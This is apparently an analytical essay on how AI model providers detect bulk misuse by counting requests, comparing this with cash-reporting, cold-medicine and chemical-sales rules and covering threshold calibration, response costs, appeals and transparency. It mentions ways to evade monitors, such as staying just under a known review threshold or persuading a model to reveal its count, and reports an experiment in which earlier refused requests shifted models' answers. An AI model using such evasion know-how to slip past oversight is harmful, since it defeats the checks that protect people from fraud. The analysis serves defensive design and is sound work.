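In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a gambler who had split his payment of a casino debt. The government had proved that he wanted to avoid the reports, but not that he knew splitting the payment was illegal. Later that year, Congress removed the need to prove that knowledge.

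The authorities then applied the offence to many people who had no other crime to hide. In 2013, the Internal Revenue Service seized nearly $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a small restaurant in Iowa. She had kept her deposits below the limit because she thought it would save the bank paperwork. Prosecutors never charged her with a crime, and the government eventually returned the money. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of structuring cases in 2017 and found that the money came from legal sources in about nine out of ten of them. Since 2019, the Internal Revenue Service has been able to seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or the person was concealing another crime.

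A provider that announces a limit of 1,000 outreach messages a week will face the same difficulty. An account that requests 990 every week might belong to a fraudster avoiding review or a charity following the rules. DEA's archived guidance for chemical sellers describes repeatedly buying the maximum as a possible warning sign, even though the limit allows it. If the provider kept the limit secret, a total just below it would be less likely to be deliberate, but honest users would not know how to stay under it, as the pharmacists discovered.

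A fixed threshold also produces a large volume of reports. US financial institutions filed about 20.8 million cash reports in fiscal year 2023, along with 4.6 million reports of activity they considered suspicious. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had looked up only about 5% of the cash reports filed between 2014 and 2023. Some agencies also search their own bulk copies of the data, so 5% may understate actual use. An unread report can become useful years later, when an investigator looks into the person it concerns. But the great majority of the reports apparently never contribute to an investigation.

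One reason for the volume of reports is that the threshold has stayed at $10,000 since the early 1970s. If it had kept up with inflation, it would have exceeded $70,000 by 2023, and GAO estimated that this would have reduced the number of reports by about 90%. Members of Congress introduced bills in 2025 to raise the threshold to $30,000. A limit on the use of language models could become outdated much faster. A business that asks for a few hundred messages a month this year may have an agent that produces tens of thousands a month next year, without becoming any less honest.

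### A fixed number for cold medicine

Pseudoephedrine relieves a blocked nose, but people can also use it to make methamphetamine. Under a federal law that took effect in 2006, a customer in a US shop may buy at most 3.6 grams in a day and 9 grams in thirty days. Some states are stricter. The shop keeps the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, checks the buyer's identity and records the sale. Many states also use a shared electronic log, which lets a pharmacy refuse a sale that would take someone over the limit even if they made their earlier purchases elsewhere.

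The limit leaves room for one person's ordinary use. An adult who took the usual maximum of 240 milligrams every day would need 7.2 grams in thirty days. But a parent buying for two people at that dose would need 14.4 grams and could buy only 9 grams. A less obvious drawback of the restrictions was that manufacturers put another decongestant, phenylephrine, into many of the products that remained on open shelves. In 2023, expert advisers to the Food and Drug Administration concluded that phenylephrine does not work as a decongestant when swallowed.

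According to a 2013 GAO report, the number of methamphetamine laboratory incidents recorded by US authorities fell from about 24,000 in 2004 to about 7,000 in 2007. It rose again to about 15,000 in 2010, partly because people bought in groups, with each buyer staying within the limit.

*Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2014) compared states that introduced restrictions at different times. It estimated that the restrictions reduced the number of laboratories by 36%, but found no evidence that people used less methamphetamine. Imports from Mexico, where large producers did not depend on American pharmacies, probably made up the difference. Fewer home laboratories still meant fewer fires and less toxic waste, but anyone who judged the restrictions only by the number of laboratories would have overestimated their effect on drug use.

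The same could happen with language models. If one provider limits bulk outreach and its fraudulent accounts disappear, its own records would not show whether the fraudsters gave up or moved to another provider or to a model they can run themselves.

### Judgement by the seller

Since February 2021, the EU's Regulation 2019/1148 has governed sales of chemicals that have ordinary uses but can also be made into explosives. Members of the public may not buy the most dangerous of these products above set concentrations unless their country issues licences and they have one. Sellers of these and a wider group of products must report suspicious purchases, including attempted ones, to a national contact point within 24 hours of deciding that they are suspicious, and may refuse the sale. Online marketplaces must also report.

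The regulation sets no quantity above which a transaction is suspicious. A seller considers whether the customer can plausibly explain what the product is for and whether the amount is unusual for legitimate use. Masters' program compared a pharmacy with its own earlier orders, so it was of little use for judging a new customer. A shop assistant can ask a first-time buyer what they plan to do with the product. If a farmer and someone with a small garden ask for the same large amount, the assistant may reasonably be concerned only about the gardener.

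For example, in April 2015, staff at a German hardware store contacted the police about a customer who had bought an unusual amount of a chemical and given a false name. The police found a pipe bomb at his home near Frankfurt, and the authorities cancelled a nearby cycle race as a precaution. In 2016, a court convicted the man of weapons and explosives offences but did not find it proven that he was planning a terrorist attack. The staff's report was useful even though the trial did not establish exactly what he intended.

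One success does not show how many suspicious customers sellers miss, or how many innocent ones they report. Most shop assistants will never meet a bomb-maker, so they have almost no practice recognising one, and nearly everyone who seems odd to them will be harmless. They may also judge people by their manner. DEA's archived list of warning signs for chemical sales includes customers who have difficulty pronouncing chemical names or do not communicate in a professional way, which could easily lead sellers to suspect recent immigrants and people running very small businesses. DEA cautions in the same list that no single sign makes an order suspicious, but a busy seller may not examine all the circumstances.

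### Open standards and fixed numbers

The table compares the four systems.

| System | What triggers action | Consequence | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled drugs, US | An order that is unusual for the customer | Investigation, or a report and refusal | Missed diversion, then refusals of legitimate orders |
| Cash, US | More than $10,000 in a day | A report, with no refusal | Millions of reports that nobody opens |
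| Pseudoephedrine, US | More than the daily or thirty-day limit | Refusal | Drug production moves elsewhere |
| Explosives precursors, EU | A transaction the seller finds suspicious | A report within 24 hours and possibly refusal | Sellers rarely see a true case |

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the work involved in writing and applying each. A rule such as "no more than 9 grams" takes more work to write than a standard such as "nothing suspicious", but less to apply, because nobody has to work out what it means in each case. Kaplow concluded that rules are better for situations that come up often, because the effort of writing the rule is spread over many decisions. By this reasoning, a provider that handles thousands of similar requests for bulk email should set a numerical limit for them. A standard would suit new kinds of misuse, such as the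 thousands of invented dating profiles, because nobody would have written a rule for them in time.

Drug wholesalers' experience suggests that the choice between a general standard and a fixed limit is less clear-cut in practice. The law gave them a standard, but their computers required numerical limits, so each company wrote its own. After the settlement, many pharmacies in effect had a fixed limit but did not know what it was, so they lacked the main advantage of having one. A provider that announces only that it acts against "unusual" use may also end up with a hidden limit that customers discover when their work stops.

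A limit also does less harm when the consequence of reaching it is mild. A shopkeeper who deposits $12,000 loses nothing when the bank files a report, even a useless one, but a patient whose pharmacy reaches a limit may go without treatment. This favours using totals to decide whom to investigate, and leaving any refusal to the investigator. The Masters ruling, however, let wholesalers refuse a suspicious order without investigating, as long as they reported it. A threshold also has to hold few enough orders for staff to investigate them properly. If it holds one in seven, staff will be tempted to accept whatever explanation they hear, as some of Masters' employees did.

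The drug cases also show that a provider should count both the misuse it misses and the legitimate requests it blocks. The DEA could fine a wholesaler for shipping suspicious orders, but nobody kept an equally careful record of the legitimate orders the wholesaler refused. A provider that measures its safety team only by the misuse it stops will probably set its thresholds too low, because that measure leaves out the legitimate users it blocks, such as charities.

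### Differences between pills and text

A pill can be taken only once, so a wholesaler that ships 1,000 pills has supplied at most 1,000 doses. Text can be copied any number of times, so a fraudster could get one persuasive appeal from a model and send it to a million people with ordinary email software, while the provider would have a record of only one message. A limit on outputs therefore does little to reduce the harm from text that works equally well on everyone. It does more against personalised messages, because the sender needs a new text for each recipient. Limits on computing capacity and concert tickets are closer to limits on medicines, because one person's use leaves less for others.

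A refusal can also do less harm when text can be copied. If the charity reaches its limit, it can reuse an appeal it already has, but a pharmacist who reaches a limit on buprenorphine cannot copy the supply already in stock.

A wholesaler knows which drug a pharmacy ordered and how much, but usually not who will take it or why, so Masters' staff had to phone pharmacies and sometimes visit them. A long queue at an odd hour could be a warning sign. A model provider often has the messages and can read a sample, unless the customer's data-retention terms prevent it. It can therefore clear many innocent accounts without contacting them, and it has less excuse for refusing service because of quantity alone. Still, the messages may not show whether an account is being misused, just as a pharmacy's sales records do not prove that its prescriptions are genuine.

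Every business that handles controlled drugs, including wholesalers and pharmacies, must also register with DEA, so the agency can add up one pharmacy's purchases from several wholesalers. Since 2019, it has let a wholesaler see how much of a drug other, unnamed wholesalers sold to a customer over six months. Model providers have no common register of customers, so a customer whose use looks small to each of three companies could be using a large amount in total without any of them knowing.

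No regulator receives reports from model providers about customers whose quantities look suspicious. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse, but that duty depends on the content, not the amount. A bank can complete a suspicious transaction and report it, but a model provider has no general reporting system to use. It has to decide whether to keep watching the account, investigate it or restrict it, using only the evidence it can gather itself. No outside body routinely checks whether it restricts too many customers or too few.

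## Setting the threshold and choosing the response

A provider that counts requests must also decide what total should trigger action and what that action should be. Providers often describe the first decision as calibration. According to OpenAI's developer page *Cybersecurity checks*, the systems that look for suspicious activity "are still being calibrated", so they may occasionally flag legitimate work. Calibration has two meanings, and a monitor can be well calibrated in one sense and badly in the other.

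### Two meanings of calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches the real frequency of misuse. For example, about 30% of accounts with a score of 0.3 should be misusing the service. A threshold is calibrated if it keeps a given type of error at or below a rate the provider has chosen, for example by flagging at most 1% of legitimate accounts.

A score can be calibrated and still not help a provider find misuse. If 100 of a million accounts are misusing the service and a program gives every account a score of 0.0001, the scores match the real frequency but don't distinguish the 100 from the rest. The provider also doesn't need calibrated scores to set a cut-off. If every score is ten times too high, the provider can still find the cut-off that only 1% of legitimate accounts exceed, because that depends only on the order of the scores.

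The two kinds of calibration also fail for different reasons. Suppose the number of misusers rises from 100 to 1,000 and nothing else changes. A threshold that flagged 1% of legitimate accounts still flags 1% of them, but a score fitted to the old frequency of misuse is now about a tenth of what it should be for most accounts. If legitimate customers start using the service differently, both the threshold and the score can be wrong.

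With a calibrated threshold, the provider can predict how many innocent customers it will interrupt. To decide what to do about a particular account, the provider also needs a calibrated score, which gives the probability that the account is misusing the service.

### Choosing a threshold by risk control

Risk control is a way of choosing a threshold that limits a particular kind of error. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, from July 2026, applies it to monitors that score a model's output as it appears. The operator collects n cases known to be harmless and chooses ε, the highest acceptable rate of false alarms. For each possible threshold λ, let R(λ) be the share of the n cases that it would flag. The operator then picks the most sensitive threshold for which

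n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

If a threshold flags k of the n cases, the left side is (k + 1)/(n + 1). Suppose a provider has the weekly totals of 999 outreach accounts that it knows are legitimate, and accepts a false alarm rate of 1%. It can flag up to nine of them, because (9 + 1)/1,000 is 1%. It therefore sets the threshold at the tenth-highest total and flags any account above that.

The added 1 represents the next account, which the provider hasn't seen yet. If that account is legitimate and resembles the other 999, its total is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the top ten, so the chance of a false alarm is 1%.

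This guarantee holds on average over all the sets of 999 accounts the provider might have collected. With any one set, the true rate could be somewhat higher, and in this example there is about a 46% chance that it is above 1%. The paper also describes a stricter version, in which the provider chooses how confident to be that the true rate is within the limit. For 95% confidence, an exact calculation would let the provider flag only four of the 999 accounts instead of nine, so the threshold would be higher and more misuse would fall below it.

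Both versions assume that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Seasonal changes in demand would break this assumption. The limit also covers only one period at a time, so weekly checks could flag far more than 1% of legitimate accounts over a year. The provider could avoid this by calibrating on each account's highest week of the year.

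#### One threshold compared with a sequential test

The researchers compared these single thresholds with two versions of E-valuator, which accumulates evidence in an e-process. All the methods used the same safety scores. On step-by-step solutions to mathematical problems, E-valuator found more of the wrong solutions, but much later than the single thresholds, which raised their alarms after about half of the steps. One version of E-valuator caught the most cases in conversations where people tried to provoke a model into harmful answers, while the single thresholds caught the most in a collection of single exchanges. A single calibrated threshold was therefore competitive with a much more complex method.

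The quality of the score mattered more. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful conversations with a classifier trained for the task, but less than 80% with a general-purpose one. The researchers also tried replacing an external checker with the model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no extra computation to obtain. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to about 50%.

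These results do not show that a simple threshold would work as well as a sequential test for detecting growing quantities. The scores measured how harmful or incorrect the text was, not its quantity, and the simple threshold ignores the order of the scores, so it can't detect growth. But a provider could use risk control to set the alarm level for a running total or a CUSUM score, since the formula works with any number that rises with suspicion.

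Risk control can limit missed cases instead of false alarms. The formula is the same, but the n cases must be known misuse, and k is the number that the threshold misses. To miss at most 5%, the provider needs at least 19 known cases. With exactly 19 it has to catch all of them, since (0 + 1)/20 is 5%, and with 99 it could miss four. It would have to accept however many false alarms the threshold produced.

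### When the odds justify acting

The formula for risk control leaves open what ε should be. That depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that an account is misusing the service, H the harm that a response would avert if it is, and C the cost of the response to the user if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C,

or, rearranged, when the odds p/(1 − p) are greater than C/H.

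After the first signal in the example of a million accounts, the odds of misuse were 1 to 125. Blocking an account at those odds is justified only if blocking a misuser prevents more than 125 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate user causes. If a blocked charity would lose $40 in time and donations, blocking a fraudster would have to prevent more than $5,000 of fraud.

H covers only the harm that the response prevents, so it leaves out harm from messages already sent and from fraud that moves to another provider.

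A milder response may prevent less harm but inconvenience legitimate users so little that the provider can justify it much sooner. The following table gives invented figures for a fraud that would otherwise take another $2,000 from its victims.

| Response | Harm averted if the account is fraudulent | Cost if it is legitimate | Odds of fraud needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the purpose | $200 | $0.50 | 1 to 400 |
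| Delay the answer for a few hours | $300 | $1.50 | 1 to 200 |
| Require proof of identity | $1,000 | $10 | 1 to 100 |
| Refuse the request | $1,600 | $40 | 1 to 40 |
| Close the account | $2,000 | $500 | 1 to 4 |

At odds of 1 to 125, only the question and the short delay are worth their cost. Two independent signals raised the odds to 100 to 125, which is enough to justify any response in the table, but the provider should refuse the requests and leave the accounts open. Among 225 such accounts, refusing the requests would avert $160,000 of fraud and cost the legitimate users $5,000. Closing all the accounts would avert another $40,000 of fraud but cost the legitimate users another $57,500.

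The table omits human review because the main benefit of review is information. Suppose a review costs $5 in staff time, flags a fraudster 75% of the time and wrongly flags a legitimate user 1% of the time, and the provider refuses the request of any flagged user. Reviewing 126 accounts at odds of 1 to 125 would cost $630, avert $1,200 of fraud on average and cost legitimate users about $50. The net benefit is about $520, compared with about $138 for asking all 126 users their purpose.

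When the possible harm is enormous, this rule could lead the provider to refuse almost everyone. If refusing a request could avert $1 billion of harm and would cost a legitimate user $40, the provider should refuse once the odds of misuse reach 1 to 25 million. No monitor can estimate a probability that small accurately. For such harms it makes more sense to restrict the capability from the start and give access to people who can show why they need it.

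The cost rule also adds up harms regardless of who bears them. Fast-growing charities and shops would be interrupted repeatedly, while most customers would never notice the monitor. A provider can make this fairer by recording which accounts it has cleared, so that the same charity doesn't have to explain its requests every December.

### From a question to a closed account

Asking users about their purpose may be informative even though dishonest users can lie. Suppose 90% of legitimate users and 60% of fraudsters give a plausible answer. A plausible answer then reduces the odds of fraud from 1 to 125 to about 1 to 188, and an implausible one raises them to about 1 to 31. On the table's figures, an implausible answer is just enough to justify refusing. An answer that the provider can check, such as a charity's registration number, would separate the two groups better.

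Slowing an answer gives the provider time to check it. OpenAI may first hold back an answer, which would normally appear word by word, while it runs additional checks. If a check fails, the user receives none of the answer. OpenAI explains in *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* that a notice about a check does not by itself mean it has found a violation. A June 2026 version of this guidance said that the message a user saw could depend on "recent activity on your account", so the response was at least partly stateful.

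A delay of a few seconds barely affects an innocent user. For bulk requests, the provider might instead release 100 messages a day. A charity that requested 640 messages would then wait a week, and a reviewer could check the first batch before the model wrote most of the rest. That wait would be tolerable for an annual appeal but too long for an appeal after an earthquake.

Requiring proof of identity is more intrusive. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that, depending on the method, Anthropic can store a scan of a government document, a photo or video of the user, and facial measurements. The policy applies to consumers and not to business customers. Verification helps the provider recognise someone it has already banned, but it does little to establish a user's purpose, since a fraudster may have a genuine passport.

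Human review should ideally come before any serious restriction, but providers don't always wait for it. If suspicious cybersecurity activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily limit access while it reviews the activity. If a business has supplied identifiers for its users, OpenAI may restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

Refusing one request is much less severe than closing an account, because the user can still make other requests. OpenAI warns account holders about some violations and gives them time to correct the problem. If they don't, it may close the account permanently. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also lists measures ranging from warning a user to throttling, limiting, suspending or terminating access. The warning seems to be a recent addition. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026), from a service that tracks changes in companies'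 terms, reports that the warning appears in a version taking effect in November 2026.

#### What appeals can correct

An appeal reduces C, the cost to the user of having a legitimate request refused, which is $40 in the table. If a quick appeal reduced this to $10, refusal would be justified at odds of misuse of 1 to 160 instead of 1 to 40, so the provider could refuse at 1 to 125. This works only if reviewers answer quickly and seldom restore fraudsters' access.

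Some decisions are hard to reverse. OpenAI currently has no way to unblock an individual user's identifier after blocking it for a violation that the company considers highly certain. But a developer who loses access under the cybersecurity checks can ask support to restore it before a seven-day period ends.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives some idea of how often appeals succeed. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals (about 3.5% of bans) and overturned 42,000 bans (about 11% of appeals).

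The number of mistaken bans could be much higher than 42,000, because some people don't know they can appeal or don't bother. If bans that weren't appealed were wrong as often as those that were, there would be about 1.2 million mistakes. That estimate is probably far too high, since someone who was wrongly banned has more reason to appeal than someone who opened hundreds of accounts for spam. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* also lists repeated violations, accounts created in unsupported locations and other breaches of its terms as reasons for bans, so the figures don't show how well Anthropic handles unusual quantities.

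### Why the right threshold changes

Use of online services is often very uneven. Suppose 990 of 1,000 legitimate accounts request 10 messages a week and the other ten request 5,000 each. Those ten accounts receive 83% of all the messages. The average is about 60 a week, although no account requests close to that number. A limit of ten times the average would flag only the ten heaviest users, which are legitimate and might all be hospitals.

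A threshold that flags 1% of 1,000 legitimate accounts each week could flag the same ten customers every time. The false alarm rate would match the provider's target, but the burden would fall on very few customers. The provider could review each of the ten once and set a limit based on that customer's needs. Anthropic's transparency figures cover bans and appeals but not how requests are distributed among customers, so outsiders can't use them to judge how concentrated the burden is.

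As agents raise the normal volume of requests, a fixed threshold flags more legitimate customers. Suppose 1% of legitimate accounts exceed 1,000 requests a week and, at high volumes, the share above a given level halves each time the level doubles, so 0.5% exceed 2,000. If every account's use triples, 3% will exceed 1,000. On a service with a million legitimate accounts, a threshold of 1,000 would then flag about 30,000 of them instead of 10,000, without any increase in misuse.

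A provider can recalibrate on recent data, but it then needs to know which recent accounts were legitimate. This hardly matters for a loose threshold. If a million accounts include 100 undetected misusers, the misusers make up at most 1% of the 10,000 accounts with the highest totals. But if the provider wants to flag only the top 100 accounts, those could all be misusers, and the provider would set its threshold above all of them.

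Known cases of misuse are even harder to collect. At a base rate of 0.01%, staff who reviewed 10,000 randomly chosen accounts would expect to find one misuser. Providers therefore learn mostly from cases that their existing monitors flagged. A threshold that catches 95% of those cases may do much worse on the kinds of misuse that the monitors miss.

Enforcement figures can also change too quickly to reveal the base rate. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and nearly eight times as many in the first half of 2026. Misuse may have increased, detection may have improved, or Anthropic may have started banning more accounts for other reasons.

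People also adapt to limits they know about. A total that was once good evidence of misuse becomes weaker evidence when misusers stay below it and honest customers organise their work around it. Providers should therefore review their thresholds regularly. OpenAI warns developers that its enforcement criteria may change as use develops and new models appear.

### What providers' rules say about volume

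Anthropic's policy sets no number of requests at which ordinary use becomes misuse. It forbids spam, as well as automated messages to voters or officials "at scale" that hide their artificial origin. It also forbids using several accounts to generate "identical or similar inputs that otherwise violate our Usage Policy". The word "otherwise" means that similarity alone isn't a violation, so a hospital can send 50,000 almost identical reminders without breaking this rule.

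In the outreach example, the fraudster breaks the rules with the first fraudulent email, while the charity can send 1,260 emails without breaking them, provided that its appeals aren't spam. The policy therefore sets the limit according to purpose, and Anthropic's monitoring staff decide when volume is a reason to investigate.

OpenAI's rules are less specific about quantity. OpenAI lists spam, phishing and "abnormal usage that raises compliance concerns" among its reasons for warning an account holder. The last of these is an open standard, like the duty of American drug wholesalers to report orders of unusual size, so an account holder can't tell whether a sudden rise to 640 messages would count. The cybersecurity checks use "defined thresholds", but OpenAI doesn't give their values.

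Providers ask for more information when they give access to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber lets approved users do security work that the company restricts for ordinary accounts. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual applicants must pass identity checks, including a government ID check. They also need a physical security key, so that someone who steals their password can't use their access. Members without a key return to the standard level of service.

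According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*, organisations must provide a list of approved users and "usage or budget limits". Users may test only systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. Before the work begins, the provider therefore knows who the users are, what they may do and the limit on their usage.

A limit agreed with the customer is more informative than a general one. If a security company has said it will use $5,000 worth of the service a month and its use suddenly reaches $50,000, its stated plans no longer explain the amount. The company may have won a large contract, or someone may have stolen its credentials. Agreed limits could also help ordinary bulk users. A charity could tell the provider in November that it expected to send 1,500 appeals in December, and the provider could check the charity once instead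 of interrupting it on the sixth day.

Requiring identity checks for every kind of bulk use would be excessive. Someone who wants hundreds of product descriptions has done nothing to warrant one, and the table's cost rule would rarely justify it. Checks are also still needed after approval. OpenAI's cybersecurity guidance advises approved developers to compare each sensitive action of an agent with the permitted scope and to have a person approve ambiguous ones.

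### Publishing a threshold or keeping it secret

If the provider publishes its threshold, customers can plan their work and ask for an exception in advance. They can also point out when the provider has applied it wrongly, and outsiders can argue that it is too low. American pharmacists had none of these advantages because wholesalers kept their limits secret.

Users may also object when a provider acts without telling them. In June, Anthropic announced that it would tell users when it rejected or downgraded their requests because of national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). A user who receives a worse answer without knowing it may rely on that answer, and has no reason to appeal.

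The main argument for keeping a threshold secret is that a known threshold is easier to avoid. This matters much more when the threshold triggers a review than when it caps output. If a provider supplies at most 1,000 outreach messages per person per week, a fraudster who knows the limit still can't get more, so the cap works even when it is public, as long as people can't open multiple accounts. But if 1,000 is only the point at which staff read a sample, a fraudster who knows this can request 999 messages every week and avoid inspection for years.

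A threshold is hard to keep secret, because customers learn roughly where it is each time they reach it. A large organisation with many accounts will learn this faster than a small charity with one. A secret threshold may therefore inconvenience honest newcomers more than the people it is meant to catch.

A provider could publish the limit on the total, what happens when a customer reaches it, and how to request more, but keep secret how it combines timing, similarity and shared payment details to choose accounts for investigation. It could also review a few randomly chosen accounts below the limit, so that someone who knew the limit could not be sure of avoiding review by staying just under it. If the limit were 1,000 messages and staff each week reviewed a random 2% of the accounts between 500 and 1,000, an account that stayed in that range for a year would have about a 65% chance of at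 least one review.

When a provider restricts someone, it can give a reason without revealing every signal. For example, it could write to a charity, "You have requested 1,260 outreach messages this week, and we need to know who they are for." The charity would then know what to explain, which it couldn't learn from a notice that mentioned only suspicious activity.

### Whether a model can count for itself

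Within a single session, a model can in principle add up what it has already supplied and mention the total. This would be an easy way to ask about purpose, because the question would come up in the conversation instead of in an email from the provider. For example, a model that had just written 20, 40 and then 80 appeals could ask where the names came from before writing 160 more.

The model may not have the full conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, explains that ChatGPT shortens very long conversations and prioritizes the newest and most relevant parts. The user may not know which parts are still available to the model. A count of requests based on the remaining text would be too low, and it would omit requests from other sessions unless the software supplied them.

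It would be simpler for a program to keep the count and give it to the model, for example as a note that the account has received 620 outreach messages this week. The program can add exactly with very little computation, and the model can then ask a sensible question and consider the answer, which the program can't do. However, a user might persuade the model to reveal the count and any threshold that came with it.

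OpenAI already asks for something similar when a model acts as an agent. The agent and the user should agree on which tasks the agent may pursue, how much money and time it may spend, and when it must stop for approval. This scope must include a time after which the agent stops, and it can include a maximum cost. Any agents it delegates work to must keep to the same scope. In OpenAI's example, an agent about to book a business trip to London proposes a total budget of $4,000 and asks the user to confirm it.

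The budget is a limit on cumulative spending, so three flights and a hotel could each be affordable but exceed it together. It is meant to protect the user from an agent that spends too much. It doesn't protect other people from the user, who can approve a larger budget. For example, a ticket reseller would confirm a request for 200 seats.

The rest of the October 2025 guidelines give a model little reason to challenge a growing total. OpenAI wants its models to assume good intentions, avoid unnecessary questions, and refuse only when higher-ranking instructions require it. A model may not make it a goal to act as "an enforcer of laws or morality". Automated monitoring and human review have that role. OpenAI has since revised the guidelines, but the main changes listed for August in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other matters, such as teenagers and false premises.

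There are good reasons for this caution. A model that questioned every large request would annoy teachers, shopkeepers and hospital staff, nearly all of whom have ordinary purposes. It would also have little evidence to judge by, because it can't check a charity register without a tool or compare the account with others. But a model can ask a question without refusing the request, and it could ask once, when the total became unusual, instead of every time. On the figures in the table, asking is worthwhile even when only one account in 400 is fraudulent.

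#### How earlier requests affect a model's answers

In an August 2026 experiment, Jordan tested whether nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google respond differently to a request when a larger one comes before it. The smaller request was for a critical opinion of one institution. The larger one was to rank all institutions of that kind, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. Each model received 60 such pairs, ten times each, and also received the smaller requests alone for comparison.

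| Model | Answered the smaller request alone | Answered it after the larger request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% |

The models nearly always declined at least part of the larger request. That refusal made Opus 5 more likely to answer the smaller request and the other three models in the table less likely to answer it. Three other Anthropic models, not in the table, also became more likely to answer it. Two smaller models, from OpenAI and Google, showed no clear change.

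Jordan also tried starting the conversation with a harmless factual question, which the models answered. This made all nine models less likely to answer the critical question that followed, by about 18 percentage points on average.

The experiment varied the scope of a request, not its quantity, and the second request was smaller than the first. In a growing-quantity pattern, by contrast, each request is larger than the last, and the model has granted all the earlier ones. Jordan's results therefore can't show whether a model would notice a total of 1,260 emails. But they suggest that providers shouldn't rely on a model's unaided reaction to earlier requests, because the same history affected different models in opposite ways.

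None of the 5,400 replies to a smaller request that followed a larger one mentioned a persuasion tactic. The models weren't instructed to look for one, so they may have been able to recognise the pattern. But the result suggests that models are unlikely to comment on a sequence of requests unless developers train or instruct them to.

To test directly how a model responds to quantity, researchers could give it the six outreach requests in one session and a single request for 640 messages in a new session. Half the conversations would contain signs of fraud, and half would come from a genuine charity. Researchers could record whether the model stated the correct total, when it first asked about the purpose, and how often it interrupted the charity. They could then repeat the test with a program supplying the total, to find out whether the model had trouble counting or deciding when to ask.
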